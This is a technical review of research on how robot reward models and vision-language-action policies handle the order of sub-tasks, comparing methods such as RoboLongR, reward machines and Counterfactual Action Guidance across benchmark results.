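*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on tasks in which order matters. In one, a robot has to open a drawer, put an object inside and close it. If the robot just closes an empty drawer, the last image looks like success, so a reward based on that image alone can't distinguish this from completing the task.

Their reward model therefore scores progress from 0 to 1 using the instruction and every frame so far. A frozen image encoder and a frozen sentence encoder, neither from CLIP, process the inputs, and a transformer learns from robot videos how to relate them. The transformer covers 100 frames at a time. For longer videos, a recurrent memory (a vector that the network keeps updating) carries information forward, so opening the drawer can still affect the score much later.

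Memory alone doesn't teach the model that a skipped step matters, because successful demonstrations never skip one. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the demonstrations into segments and, half of the time, swap two neighbouring segments. Each segment still plays forwards. In a normal demonstration of *T* frames, the target score at frame *t* is initially $(t/T)^2$. In a shuffled one, the target is zero from the first displaced frame onwards. With three segments of equal length, the targets are:

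| Video | After the first segment | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, place, close | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Open, close, place | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The first round of training divides the videos into equal segments. The second round cuts them where the first model's predicted progress changes sharply, which may not match the boundaries between sub-tasks.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward model used as the main comparison. It also predicts progress from all the frames so far, and its training includes two kinds of artificial failure. In one, a successful video plays up to some frame and then runs backwards for a while, so a robot that has just grasped a cup seems to drop it, and the target score falls. In the other, a video is paired with the instruction for a different task, and the target is zero throughout. The model can learn from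 these failures that progress can be lost and that a video can show the wrong task, but neither kind contains the right steps in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues retrained ReWiND on their own data and tested both models on 180 new demonstrations, ten for each of 18 tasks. They altered each demonstration in three ways and measured how far the average score fell.

| Alteration | Fall in ReWiND's score | Fall in RoboLongR's score |
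|---|---|---|
| Two segments swapped | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Part of the video running backwards | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| A segment replaced by the same step from another demonstration | 0.03 | 0.05 |

RoboLongR scored the original above the swapped version in 90.0% of pairs, and ReWiND did so in 55.0%, where guessing would give 50%. ReWiND never trained on swapped segments, so a model with the same design might still learn to detect them if it did.

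### From a better score to a better policy

The policies first learned to imitate 20 demonstrations per task, then trained with reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps per task, using the reward model's score as the reward. None of the 18 tasks had appeared in the reward model's pretraining, which used 88 other simulated tasks and 4,000 real robot videos. Nine of the 18 tasks, such as the drawer task, have strict physical prerequisites, while the other nine, such as setting a table, allow some freedom in the order of their steps. Success rates in the table are percentages, from 150 attempts per task.

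| Training | All 18 tasks | Strict prerequisites | Flexible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Imitation, then a reward only for success | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Imitation, then LIV similarity | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Imitation, then ReWiND | 22.6 | 23.6 | 21.6 |
| Imitation, then RoboLongR | 31.8 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

Policies that practised with similarity scores from the embedding model LIV as rewards ended up worse than policies trained by imitation alone. This result doesn't cleanly test LIV's sensitivity to order, because LIV wasn't fine-tuned on these robots' demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also rescaled its rewards within each attempt, so the best-scoring frame got the top reward even if the attempt failed.

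The ablations, which removed one component at a time, help explain why RoboLongR did better. Removing the shuffled segments caused the largest drop in average success, from 31.8% to 24.3%. Removing the recurrent memory lowered it to 28.9%. RoboLongR also had the advantage of a correction during practice, which ReWiND lacked. Whenever three failed attempts in a row at a task had each scored above 0.65 at some point, an extra training step pushed the scores for all three towards zero. Without this correction, success was 28.4%, still well above ReWiND's 22.6%.

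So the shuffled segments account for most of the gap between the two methods. But they may help in ways other than teaching order. They are also the only examples in RoboLongR's pretraining whose target drops to zero and stays there, and a model might benefit from any failures labelled this way. The gain over ReWiND was larger on tasks with strict prerequisites (14.2 points) than on flexible ones (4.2 points), which favours the explanation based on order. But the two groups also differ in other ways, since stacking chairs and pouring water require different skills from placing books on a shelf.

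On a real robot arm, RoboLongR's policies succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND's succeeded in 10 of 40. The difference was largest for the drawer task (7 of 10 against 2 of 10) and smallest for wiping a board (7 of 10 against 5 of 10). With ten trials per task, the results for single tasks are uncertain.

Even the better reward has a flaw unrelated to order. The policy earns the progress score at every step, and success ends the episode without a bonus. With Chen and colleagues' discount of 0.99, a policy that stays at a score of 0.8 for 300 more steps earns a discounted total of about 76, while one that finishes at once earns about 1. They acknowledge that this can favour long, unfinished attempts.

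### Demonstrated order and instructed order

A swapped video can look wrong for reasons other than its order. Suppose a demonstration shows an apple and then a banana going onto a tray. In the swapped video, the banana lands next to an apple that is already there, then both fruits vanish and the apple arrives. A model could reject the video because of this impossible jump. The replaced segments in the third test were meant to control for such cuts, but Chen and colleagues chose replacements that fit what came before and after, so those cuts are probably smoother than the ones in the swapped videos.

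The ranking test also treats every original as better than its swapped version, even for tasks with a flexible order, which supply 90 of the 180 pairs. To reach 90.0% overall, RoboLongR must have ranked the original higher in at least 72 of those 90. Some of these swaps break a necessary order, such as grasping a plate before placing it, but others may just switch the order of two plates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training can penalize valid alternatives.

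Recordings of real failures avoid the problem of cuts. In Chen and colleagues' examples, ReWiND gave substantial rewards to failed attempts that had skipped a prerequisite, while RoboLongR separated these attempts more clearly from successful ones, except on board wiping. This is good evidence that RoboLongR's reward depends on history, though it comes from only a few videos.

RoboLongR's results aren't evidence that its reward takes the order of steps from the instruction. Training always pairs each video with its own instruction, so the model can often identify the task from the scene and learn the usual order. For example, a drawer with an object beside it suggests "open, place, close" regardless of the instruction. Among the 88 pretraining tasks, the clearest exception is pushing buttons "in the specified order".

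None of the 18 evaluation tasks requires the reward to favour the opposite order when the instruction reverses the steps. In each task, physics or the goal fixes the order, or several orders are acceptable. Chen and colleagues didn't test a pair like "apple, then banana" and "banana, then apple" with real videos of both. If the demonstrations had all put the apple first, the reward might well still favour putting the apple first under the second instruction. The reward can also distinguish the two instructions only if the frozen sentence encoder represents them differently, which Chen and colleagues didn't measure.

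### A machine for each order

A reward machine records the order outside the embedding. It consists of a few states, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. The rules depend on labels such as "green pressed", which a person or a vision model assigns to each image. If *U* is the set of states and *P* the set of labels, the two parts are

$$\delta_u: U\times 2^{P}\to U,\qquad \delta_r: U\times U\to\mathbb{R}$$

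where $2^P$ means all combinations of labels that could hold at once. For "press the green button, then the red one", three states are enough:

$$0\xrightarrow{\text{green}}1\xrightarrow{\text{red}}2$$

Reaching state 2 earns a reward of 1, and any other press leaves the state unchanged. The machine for the reversed instruction swaps the two labels.

| Presses | States for "green, then red" | Reward | States for "red, then green" | Reward |
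|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, red | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Red, green | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Green, green | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Red, red | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

No reward based on single images can produce either of these reward columns when the buttons spring back. The policy also receives the machine's state, so it can distinguish the idle panel before the first press from the identical panel between the presses. (Pressing red, green and red again would earn the reward for "green, then red". If the first red press should count as a failure, the machine needs a fourth state for that.)

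The machine's rules need more care when objects stay where the robot puts them. If the two rules are "apple on the tray" and "banana on the tray", a robot that places the banana first still earns the full reward once it adds the apple. Robometer's two-stage setup has the same problem. The first rule should instead require an apple and no banana, and the second should require both. A robot that starts with the banana then has to remove it before it can make progress.

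### Recognizing the sub-tasks

*RM-VLM* automates both halves of this approach. Gemma-4-31B turns an instruction into labels and a machine, then answers a simple question about each label, such as "Is the drawer open?". It doesn't have to match images to a sentence about order, because it has already converted the sentence into rules.

The language half worked well. Gemma wrote a machine equivalent to an expert's in all 120 runs when given suitable labels, and in 114 of 120 when it also had to invent the labels. The policy experiments used the experts' machines, so the results mainly measure the visual half. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the twelve tasks. In the first two methods, the same model receives the whole instruction and either estimates progress from shuffled frames, as in GVL, or judges whether the task is complete.

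| Task | GVL | Judging completion | Reward machine | Reward machine with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: red, then green, then blue triangle | 31 | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Grid: all six objects, reds before blues before greens | 0 | 0 | 98 | 99 |
| 3D room: red, then green, then blue box | 21 | 20 | 74 | 75 |
| 3D room: a ball, then a box, then another ball | 38 | 44 | 93 | 93 |
| Robot: put cube in drawer and open window | 2 | 0 | 73 | 72 |
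| Robot: close drawer and window, then lock both | 10 | 9 | 53 | 97 |

In the grid and the 3D room, the policies for the first two methods also had memory, so the policy's ability to remember what it had done doesn't fully explain the machines' advantage there. A smaller experiment suggests that the reward contributes. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", the correlation between GVL's progress estimates and the true order of the frames was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, which made the history visible in each image. Splitting the video where the first sub-task ended and estimating progress separately in each part raised it to 0.99.

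The grid tasks also come close to testing reversal. One instruction asks for red, then green, then blue triangles. Another asks for red, then blue, then green objects while avoiding triangles. Separate policies learned the two instructions from the same recorded episodes, with only the rewards and machine states changed, and succeeded 100% and 95% of the time, respectively. This shows that changing the machine can change the order that a policy learns. It doesn't show that one policy can switch between orders, because each instruction had its own policy and the shapes differed as well as the order.

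True labels made a clear difference on only one of the twelve tasks, the last in the table, where they raised success from 53% to 97%. Gemma was right about whether the window was fully open in only 59.0% of frames, less than the 63.9% it would have scored by always answering no. However, a different learning algorithm reached 92% on this task with the same faulty labels, so some algorithms tolerate such errors much better than others.

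Small error rates can cause many failures because the machine carries a mistake forward. Randomly flipping 2% of the true labels in the grid caused nearly five errors per episode, since each image has five labels and an episode lasts about 47 steps. On the task with all six objects, a machine that accepted every label ended up in a wrong state in 46% of episodes, and policy success fell from 98% to 55%.

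RM-VLM reduces the effect of wrong labels by keeping a probability for each state instead of committing to one. After each image, it updates the probabilities using the labels' known error rates and facts about the scene. In the grid, for example, every object has both a colour and a shape, so if the vision model outputs "red" but no shape, the label is probably wrong. In one worked example, a simple machine would register that the agent had reached a red object, while RM-VLM still assigns a 94% probability that it hasn't. With 2% of labels flipped, this kept the success rate at 79%. The method still requires some manual work because it needs episodes with true labels to estimate the error rates.

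### Tracking completion without tracking order

T²-VLM, the method in *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also breaks a task into sub-goals, but it keeps only a record of which ones are complete. It prompts a vision-language model once, at the start of an episode, to list the sub-goals and identify which are already met. A separate model then tracks the objects through the video. A particle filter, which maintains many weighted guesses about the true state, uses the objects' positions to update the record. The reward depends on how the record changes.

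This made the rewards more accurate and required fewer calls to the vision-language model. When a robot sorted cubes into bowls of the same colour, asking Qwen2-VL-72B about every sub-goal at every step gave the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for T²-VLM with the same model. For stacking a tower, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 82.7%. Policies trained on these rewards recovered from 93% of deliberate disruptions, such as a collapsing tower or a closing drawer, while the better of two methods based on language models recovered from 53%. Accuracy still drops when the first answer is wrong, which happened most often with the relation "next to".

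These gains don't extend to enforcing an order. The tasks specify final arrangements, including a tower with its colours in a given sequence. The tower's lower blocks have to be placed first, whatever the reward. For the fruit tray, the record has one entry for the apple and one for the banana. Either order changes these entries by the same amounts, so the total reward is the same without discounting. A reward machine could use such a record as its labels and add a rule about order.

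### An ordered list as an input

With Grana, a reward model from Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), the user supplies the sub-tasks as an ordered list. Given the list and the camera images, the model picks the sub-task that is currently unfinished and estimates its progress *p*, between 0 and 1. If *k* of the *K* sub-tasks come before it in the list, overall progress is

$$\hat P=\frac{k+p}{K}$$

One of the tasks, assembling a toy aeroplane, has nine sub-tasks. In the seventh, the robot inserts a screw, which it then tightens with a drill. With the screw halfway in, progress is 6.5/9. If the robot drops the screw, progress falls back to 6/9. Picking up the drill at that point doesn't increase progress, because in training a later sub-task counts as zero while an earlier one is unfinished.

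Recognition is again the weak point. The formula gives full credit for every sub-task before the selected one, so if Grana wrongly selects the drill step, the missing screw counts as inserted and progress jumps to at least 7/9. On a ten-step model car it had not trained on, Grana selected the right sub-task 69.5% of the time. Training on 15 labelled recordings of that task raised this to 94.7%. GPT-6 Astra was right 86.6% of the time without any such training, and using the list cut its error in estimating progress by two thirds. But each estimate took GPT-6 about 42 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for Grana, and scoring one recording cost about $38. At that speed and price, even a very capable generative model is hard to use as a reward for every step of training.

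Cao and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded actions, using Grana's scores to give more weight to the actions that made progress. In the first round, success was 58% on both the aeroplane and the car, compared with 42% for unweighted imitation. With 12 trials per task, the difference is only two successes on each.

Using Grana during execution had a larger effect, in a test where a robot assembled a toy tractor. If progress stalled or the selected sub-task jumped ahead, the robot paused, predicted the results of several possible movements and chose the one that Grana scored highest. It completed 9 of 10 assemblies this way, compared with 2 of 10 without planning. Some failures without planning were errors of order, such as reaching for the drill before mounting a wheel. Others were dropped or tilted wheels, and the experiment didn't test a planner without Grana, so it's unclear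 how much of the improvement came from doing the sub-tasks in order.

Because the list is an input, a user can reverse it without changing the model. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, and there are two reasons to expect errors. First, Grana uses images from eight moments around the current time and doesn't record which sub-tasks were completed earlier. If the green button was pressed long ago and has sprung back, the images don't show that it was pressed. Second, objects again stay in place. With the list "apple, banana", a banana placed too early starts to count as soon as the apple is placed, and progress can jump to 100%. Rewards based on changes in progress would then add up to the same total as for the correct order, apart from discounting.

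## Policies given reordered instructions

A reward such as RoboLongR's affects a policy only during training. At run time, the policy must get the order of its sub-tasks from its instruction and observations. When researchers reorder the sub-tasks in the instruction, the robot often still follows the order from training.

### One goal at a time in Minecraft

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that plays Minecraft and takes its goals as embeddings. The embeddings come from MineCLIP, a model like CLIP trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. Each embedding covers 16 frames, less than a second of play. To train the policy, the researchers picked random moments in recorded games, treated the clip at each moment as the goal of the actions before it, and had the policy reproduce those actions. A separate network converts a text instruction into the embedding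 of a suitable clip.

A clip of tower building can show the tower going up, but not the digging that came before. When the agent's only goal was a clip of tower building or plank crafting, it almost never succeeded. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave it the goal of collecting materials for a fixed number of steps, then switched to the goal for the final task, it built a tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%.

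In this method, called prompt chaining, a person sets the order by writing the list, and a timer moves the agent on to the next item. The single goal never mentioned collecting dirt, and the agent didn't work out that missing step for itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MineCLIP confuses two orders.

### Completing tasks without an instruction

A VLA receives the words of its instruction, which give it more information than a single embedding would. Fang and colleagues tested how much VLAs depend on those words by removing them. They used LIBERO, a popular benchmark of simulated robot tasks, and policies trained on it. The table gives success rates in percent.

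| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5, the successor to π0 | Images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
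| π0.5 | Images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 85.0% of the long tasks without an instruction, so the scene must have been enough to determine which steps to perform. A high score on these tasks therefore doesn't show that a policy gets the order from language. The ten "Goal" tasks, however, all share one scene. A policy that always performed the same task would score about 10%, which is roughly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored without an instruction.

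Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scenes but pairs them with instructions for other tasks that are possible there. It has 50 tasks, and each policy attempted each task 50 times. On average, π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the requested task in 13.2%. In 60.9%, it instead completed the task it had been trained on in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the task from training in 78.6%.

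The object that the robot had practised with seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers removed it from one group of tasks and left the instructions unchanged, average success across the three policies doubled, from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do more of the requested tasks than they did with the object present. However, most LIBERO-CF instructions name a new object or place rather than reverse the order of two steps.

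### Reversing the apple and the banana

Fang and colleagues tested instruction order on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, one demonstration of the reverse order, and one of placing only the apple. They then gave the robot each of the three instructions ten times. Each cell in the table shows the number of attempts at that behaviour, with the number of successful attempts in brackets. "With guidance" refers to a method explained below.

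| Policy | Instruction | Apple, then banana | Banana, then apple | Apple only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Apple, then banana | 10 (9) | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | Banana, then apple | 4 (4) | 6 (5) | 0 |
| π0.5 | Apple only | 8 (8) | 0 | 2 (2) |
| π0.5 with guidance | Apple, then banana | 10 (8) | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 with guidance | Banana, then apple | 3 (2) | 7 (4) | 0 |
| π0.5 with guidance | Apple only | 3 (3) | 0 | 7 (7) |

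The robot still started with the apple in four of ten trials when the instruction reversed the order. When told to place only the apple, it went on to place the banana in eight.

Yet the policy did respond to the order. It went for the banana first in six of ten trials with the reversed instruction and in none with the original. If the instruction made no difference, all six banana-first trials would fall under the same instruction only about 1% of the time. How often the robot follows the reversed order is much less certain, since six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

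The policy may have reached for whichever fruit was named first, or it may have learned what to do for that sentence from the single reversed demonstration. "Put the apple on the tray after the banana" would be a better test, because it names the apple first but requires the policy to move the banana first.

This experiment also shows that checking only the final scene can overstate success. With the reversed instruction, nine of the ten trials ended with both fruits on the tray, but only five followed the instruction.

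### Counterfactual Action Guidance

To make policies respond more strongly to language, Fang and colleagues propose Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). At each moment, it computes the movement a policy would make with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and the movement a policy would make from the images alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}}=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

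Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and setting ω = 0 removes the instruction's effect. The experiments with π0.5 used ω = 1.5. Suppose the apple is to the robot's left and the banana to its right. Given only the images, the policy would move the gripper 4 cm left. With the instruction to start with the banana, it would move the gripper only 1 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm right. Guidance with ω = 1.5 increases that shift to 4.5 cm, so the gripper moves 0.5 cm right, towards the banana.

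The movement without an instruction can come from the same VLA with its instruction removed, or from a second model trained on images alone. The robot experiments used a second model. In simulation, using a second model raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. Too large an ω makes the movements less accurate.

STEVE-1 uses an earlier form of the same idea, because its policy also tended to ignore its goal and do what it usually did. Its formula is the same if ω = 1 + λ, but applies to the policy's scores for possible actions instead of movements. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood.

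Guidance can only enlarge a difference that is already there. For two instructions $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ in the same scene, the image-only movement cancels, leaving

$$a_{\text{CAG}}(\ell_1)-a_{\text{CAG}}(\ell_2)=\omega\,[a_{\text{cond}}(\ell_1)-a_{\text{cond}}(\ell_2)]$$

If the policy made identical movements for the two fruit orders, the right side would be zero, and no value of ω could make the movements differ. A clear improvement on the reversed task would therefore be good evidence that the policy had received information about order.

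With guidance, the robot attempted the reversed order in only one more trial, seven instead of six, and completed it in four instead of five. Fang and colleagues write that success improved on all the long-horizon variants, but by their counts it fell on this one. The six-to-zero contrast without guidance is better evidence that the order in the instruction had some effect on what the robot did. Guidance had a larger effect on the apple-only instruction, where the number of correct trials rose from two to seven, but that result concerns when to stop, not which fruit comes first.

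### New combinations of practised steps

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests order with a simulated fast-food task. In training, the robot packs a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. In the test, it is told to pack fries and then a drink. The table gives success rates in percent for three VLAs.

| Policy | Burger, then fries (trained) | Burger, then drink (trained) | Fries, then drink (new) |
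|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60 | 45 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Being-H0.5 | 65 | 40 | 0 |

With the new instruction, the policies tended to reach for the burger, which came first in every training sequence. Since they went wrong at the first step, the result doesn't show whether they could have handled the fries and drink in the right order.

Even the scores on the trained tasks are weak evidence that the policies used the instruction. If both tasks start from the same scene, a policy that ignored the instruction could pack the burger and then pick one of the other two items. Its two success rates would add up to at most 100%. The policies' actual sums are 105%, 115% and 105%.

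A variation of the task shows how policies can track progress from the scene instead of the instruction. Every training episode started with two burgers on the table, and the robot packed one first, so a single remaining burger always meant that the fries came next. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went for the fries.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, combined two tasks that a policy could already do, putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on. When told to do the first and then the second, the policy consistently failed and replayed fragments of movements from its training. The paper presents this as an example, without success rates. The example tests whether a policy can continue from one step to the next more than whether it follows the order given, and the final scene would be the same if the robot turned the stove on first.

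The policies' movements also hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters. Their formal definition of success has a further weakness for sequences, because an attempt succeeds if the required condition holds at any moment. If the condition were "the apple is on the tray", all ten of π0.5's apple-only trials would pass as soon as the apple landed, including the eight in which the robot went on to the banana.

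*APT* (2026) reports similar trouble with chained instructions. π0.5 failed all 20 attempts for language-related reasons. It got the task wrong in 12 and details within a task wrong in 8. The policy that *APT* proposes did better, but it sometimes put the object in a box and then failed to close the box, which was the next step.

### Orders absent from training

The training data in these tests strongly favour one order or one first step. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MaskHarness-WAM*, used a more balanced design on a real two-armed robot. The robot has to move four identical blocks, or four identical test tubes, in an order that the instruction specifies by position. Of the 24 possible orders, training covered 18 for the blocks and 15 for the tubes. The tests with four objects used the remaining orders, and further tests used three or five objects. A trial succeeds only if the robot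 completes every step in the right order.

The table gives success rates in percent, from 25 trials per cell. Fast-WAM and MaskWAM are world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as movements. The "Random order" row shows what a robot with perfect movements would score by choosing an order at random.

| Method | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 5 blocks | 3 tubes | 4 tubes | 5 tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
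| Random order | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| π0 | 20 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Fast-WAM | 24 | 12 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| MaskWAM | 56 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| MaskHarness-WAM | 88 | 84 | 84 | 96 | 88 | 88 |

π0 did much better than chance on unseen orders of four objects, and it got 60% of the three-tube trials right. This is probably the best evidence here that a policy without outside help can follow an order it never practised. It is still unreliable, and it failed completely with five objects.

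MaskHarness-WAM succeeds because the policy never has to follow a sequence. A planner splits the instruction into an ordered list. For each item, a segmentation model marks the target in the camera image, and the vision-language model Qwen3.5 checks that the target is correct. The policy then performs that single step, and Qwen3.5 compares images from before and after to determine whether to move on. This is also prompt chaining, but a visual check triggers the next step instead of a timer.

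In the same trials, Huang and colleagues asked policies trained on four-step sequences to move one block and then stop. The three policies without the planner failed in all four of their trials, while MaskHarness-WAM succeeded in all four. These are too few trials to estimate success rates precisely, but the results follow the same pattern as those for the apple-only instruction.

A large generative model can also control the robot's movements directly. In *Next-Manip* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 shares control of a robot arm with GPT-6 Astra. A small model selects which of them acts at each point, and Astra also receives key moments from one demonstration. When instructed to stack blocks in a given colour order, π0.5 alone succeeded in 8 of 20 trials and the combined system in 16 of 20.

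This fits with the high accuracy of the best generative models on questions about order, but the gain may not come from handling order better. On a general pickup task, sharing control raised success from 20% to 65%, so Astra probably also helped by choosing objects and correcting mistakes. Order is also easier to check in a stack than in a tray of fruit, because the finished tower shows which block went down first.

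Another option is to change the form of the instruction. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TL-VLA, which replaces the sentence with a graph written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "until". The graph specifies the objects, the required relations between them and any required order. It doesn't record which steps the robot has finished, so the policy must still judge progress from the scene.

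On planning tasks that were not in the training data, TL-VLA, which received graphs and had special pretraining, scored 59.6%. A policy with the same graphs but no special pretraining scored 48.4%, and a policy that received sentences scored 37.0%. The pretraining helped most with several goals, sequences and partial orders. The sentences sometimes left the order unstated, so these results don't show that the sentence-based policy misread words such as "then". On CALVIN, a benchmark that gives the robot five tasks one after another, the policy with graphs but no special pretraining did worse than the policy with sentences, completing an average of 2.7 tasks in a row compared with 3.5.

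### Missing order or ignored instructions

A robot may get the order wrong because its policy represents both instructions almost identically, in which case it needs a better encoder or a different kind of input. Or the policy may have learned to choose movements from the scene rather than the instruction, in which case it needs training data where the correct movements depend on the instruction.

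STEVE-1's goal is an embedding of less than a second of video, which is too short to show two long steps. For a goal like this, missing information is a more natural explanation than a policy that uses the goal poorly.

For VLAs, there is more evidence of ignored instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the object named in the instruction. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and for the old one in 80.8%. Yet a linear probe could identify the newly named object almost perfectly from π0.5's internal representation of the instruction.

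*ManipScope* (2026) found the same kind of failure on a larger scale. In one set of 940 test scenes, policies followed every instruction in 3.1% of scenes and moved the same object first regardless of the instruction in 68.5%. The paper's model of random choice, which ignores the instruction, gives 16.0% and 33.3%, so the policies repeated the same first choice more often than they would have by chance.

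Policies use language when their training requires it. According to *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), earlier studies found that policies trained on LIBERO carry out a default task when the instruction is empty, but switch tasks when given another task's instruction in LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene. A few extra demonstrations can also help. When Fang and colleagues added two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, π0.5's success on that instruction rose from 0 to 8 out of 10. Two demonstrations of picking up the right-hand cup raised success only from 0 to 2.

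Nearly all of this evidence concerns which object the robot chooses, and order could be harder to represent. A probe can detect a new object from the new word in the instruction, but reversing the order of the fruit adds no new word. Jiang and colleagues also averaged the representations of the instruction's tokens before applying the probe, which can discard order, as averaging video frames can. The near-perfect result for objects may therefore not hold for order.

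Some results suggest that policies also fail for reasons other than ignoring instructions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, π0 trained on many orders, so it had no single order to default to, but it still got only 28% of the four-block trials right. Confusing identical blocks could explain part of this. The fast-food study found that the vision-language model InternVL-3.5 scored 40.8% on a planning test with 8 billion parameters but 33.4% with 2 billion, and further training that included robot data didn't restore the smaller model's score. The small models inside robot policies may therefore represent sequences less well than the large models that answer questions about order accurately.

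Lack of memory is unlikely to have caused the errors with the apple and banana, because the tray shows which steps are done. The policy also seems to have picked up at least some order information, since the robot started with the banana only when the instruction said to. Its four wrong starts most likely happened because 20 demonstrations of one order outweighed a weak response to the instruction.

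A fairer test would use equal numbers of demonstrations for each order, in the same scenes and with several pairs of objects. It would test both orders of a new pair, using "before" and "after" as well as "then", and score the order in which the robot acted. If the policy still failed, probing it for which object comes first could help show whether the order information was missing or unused.
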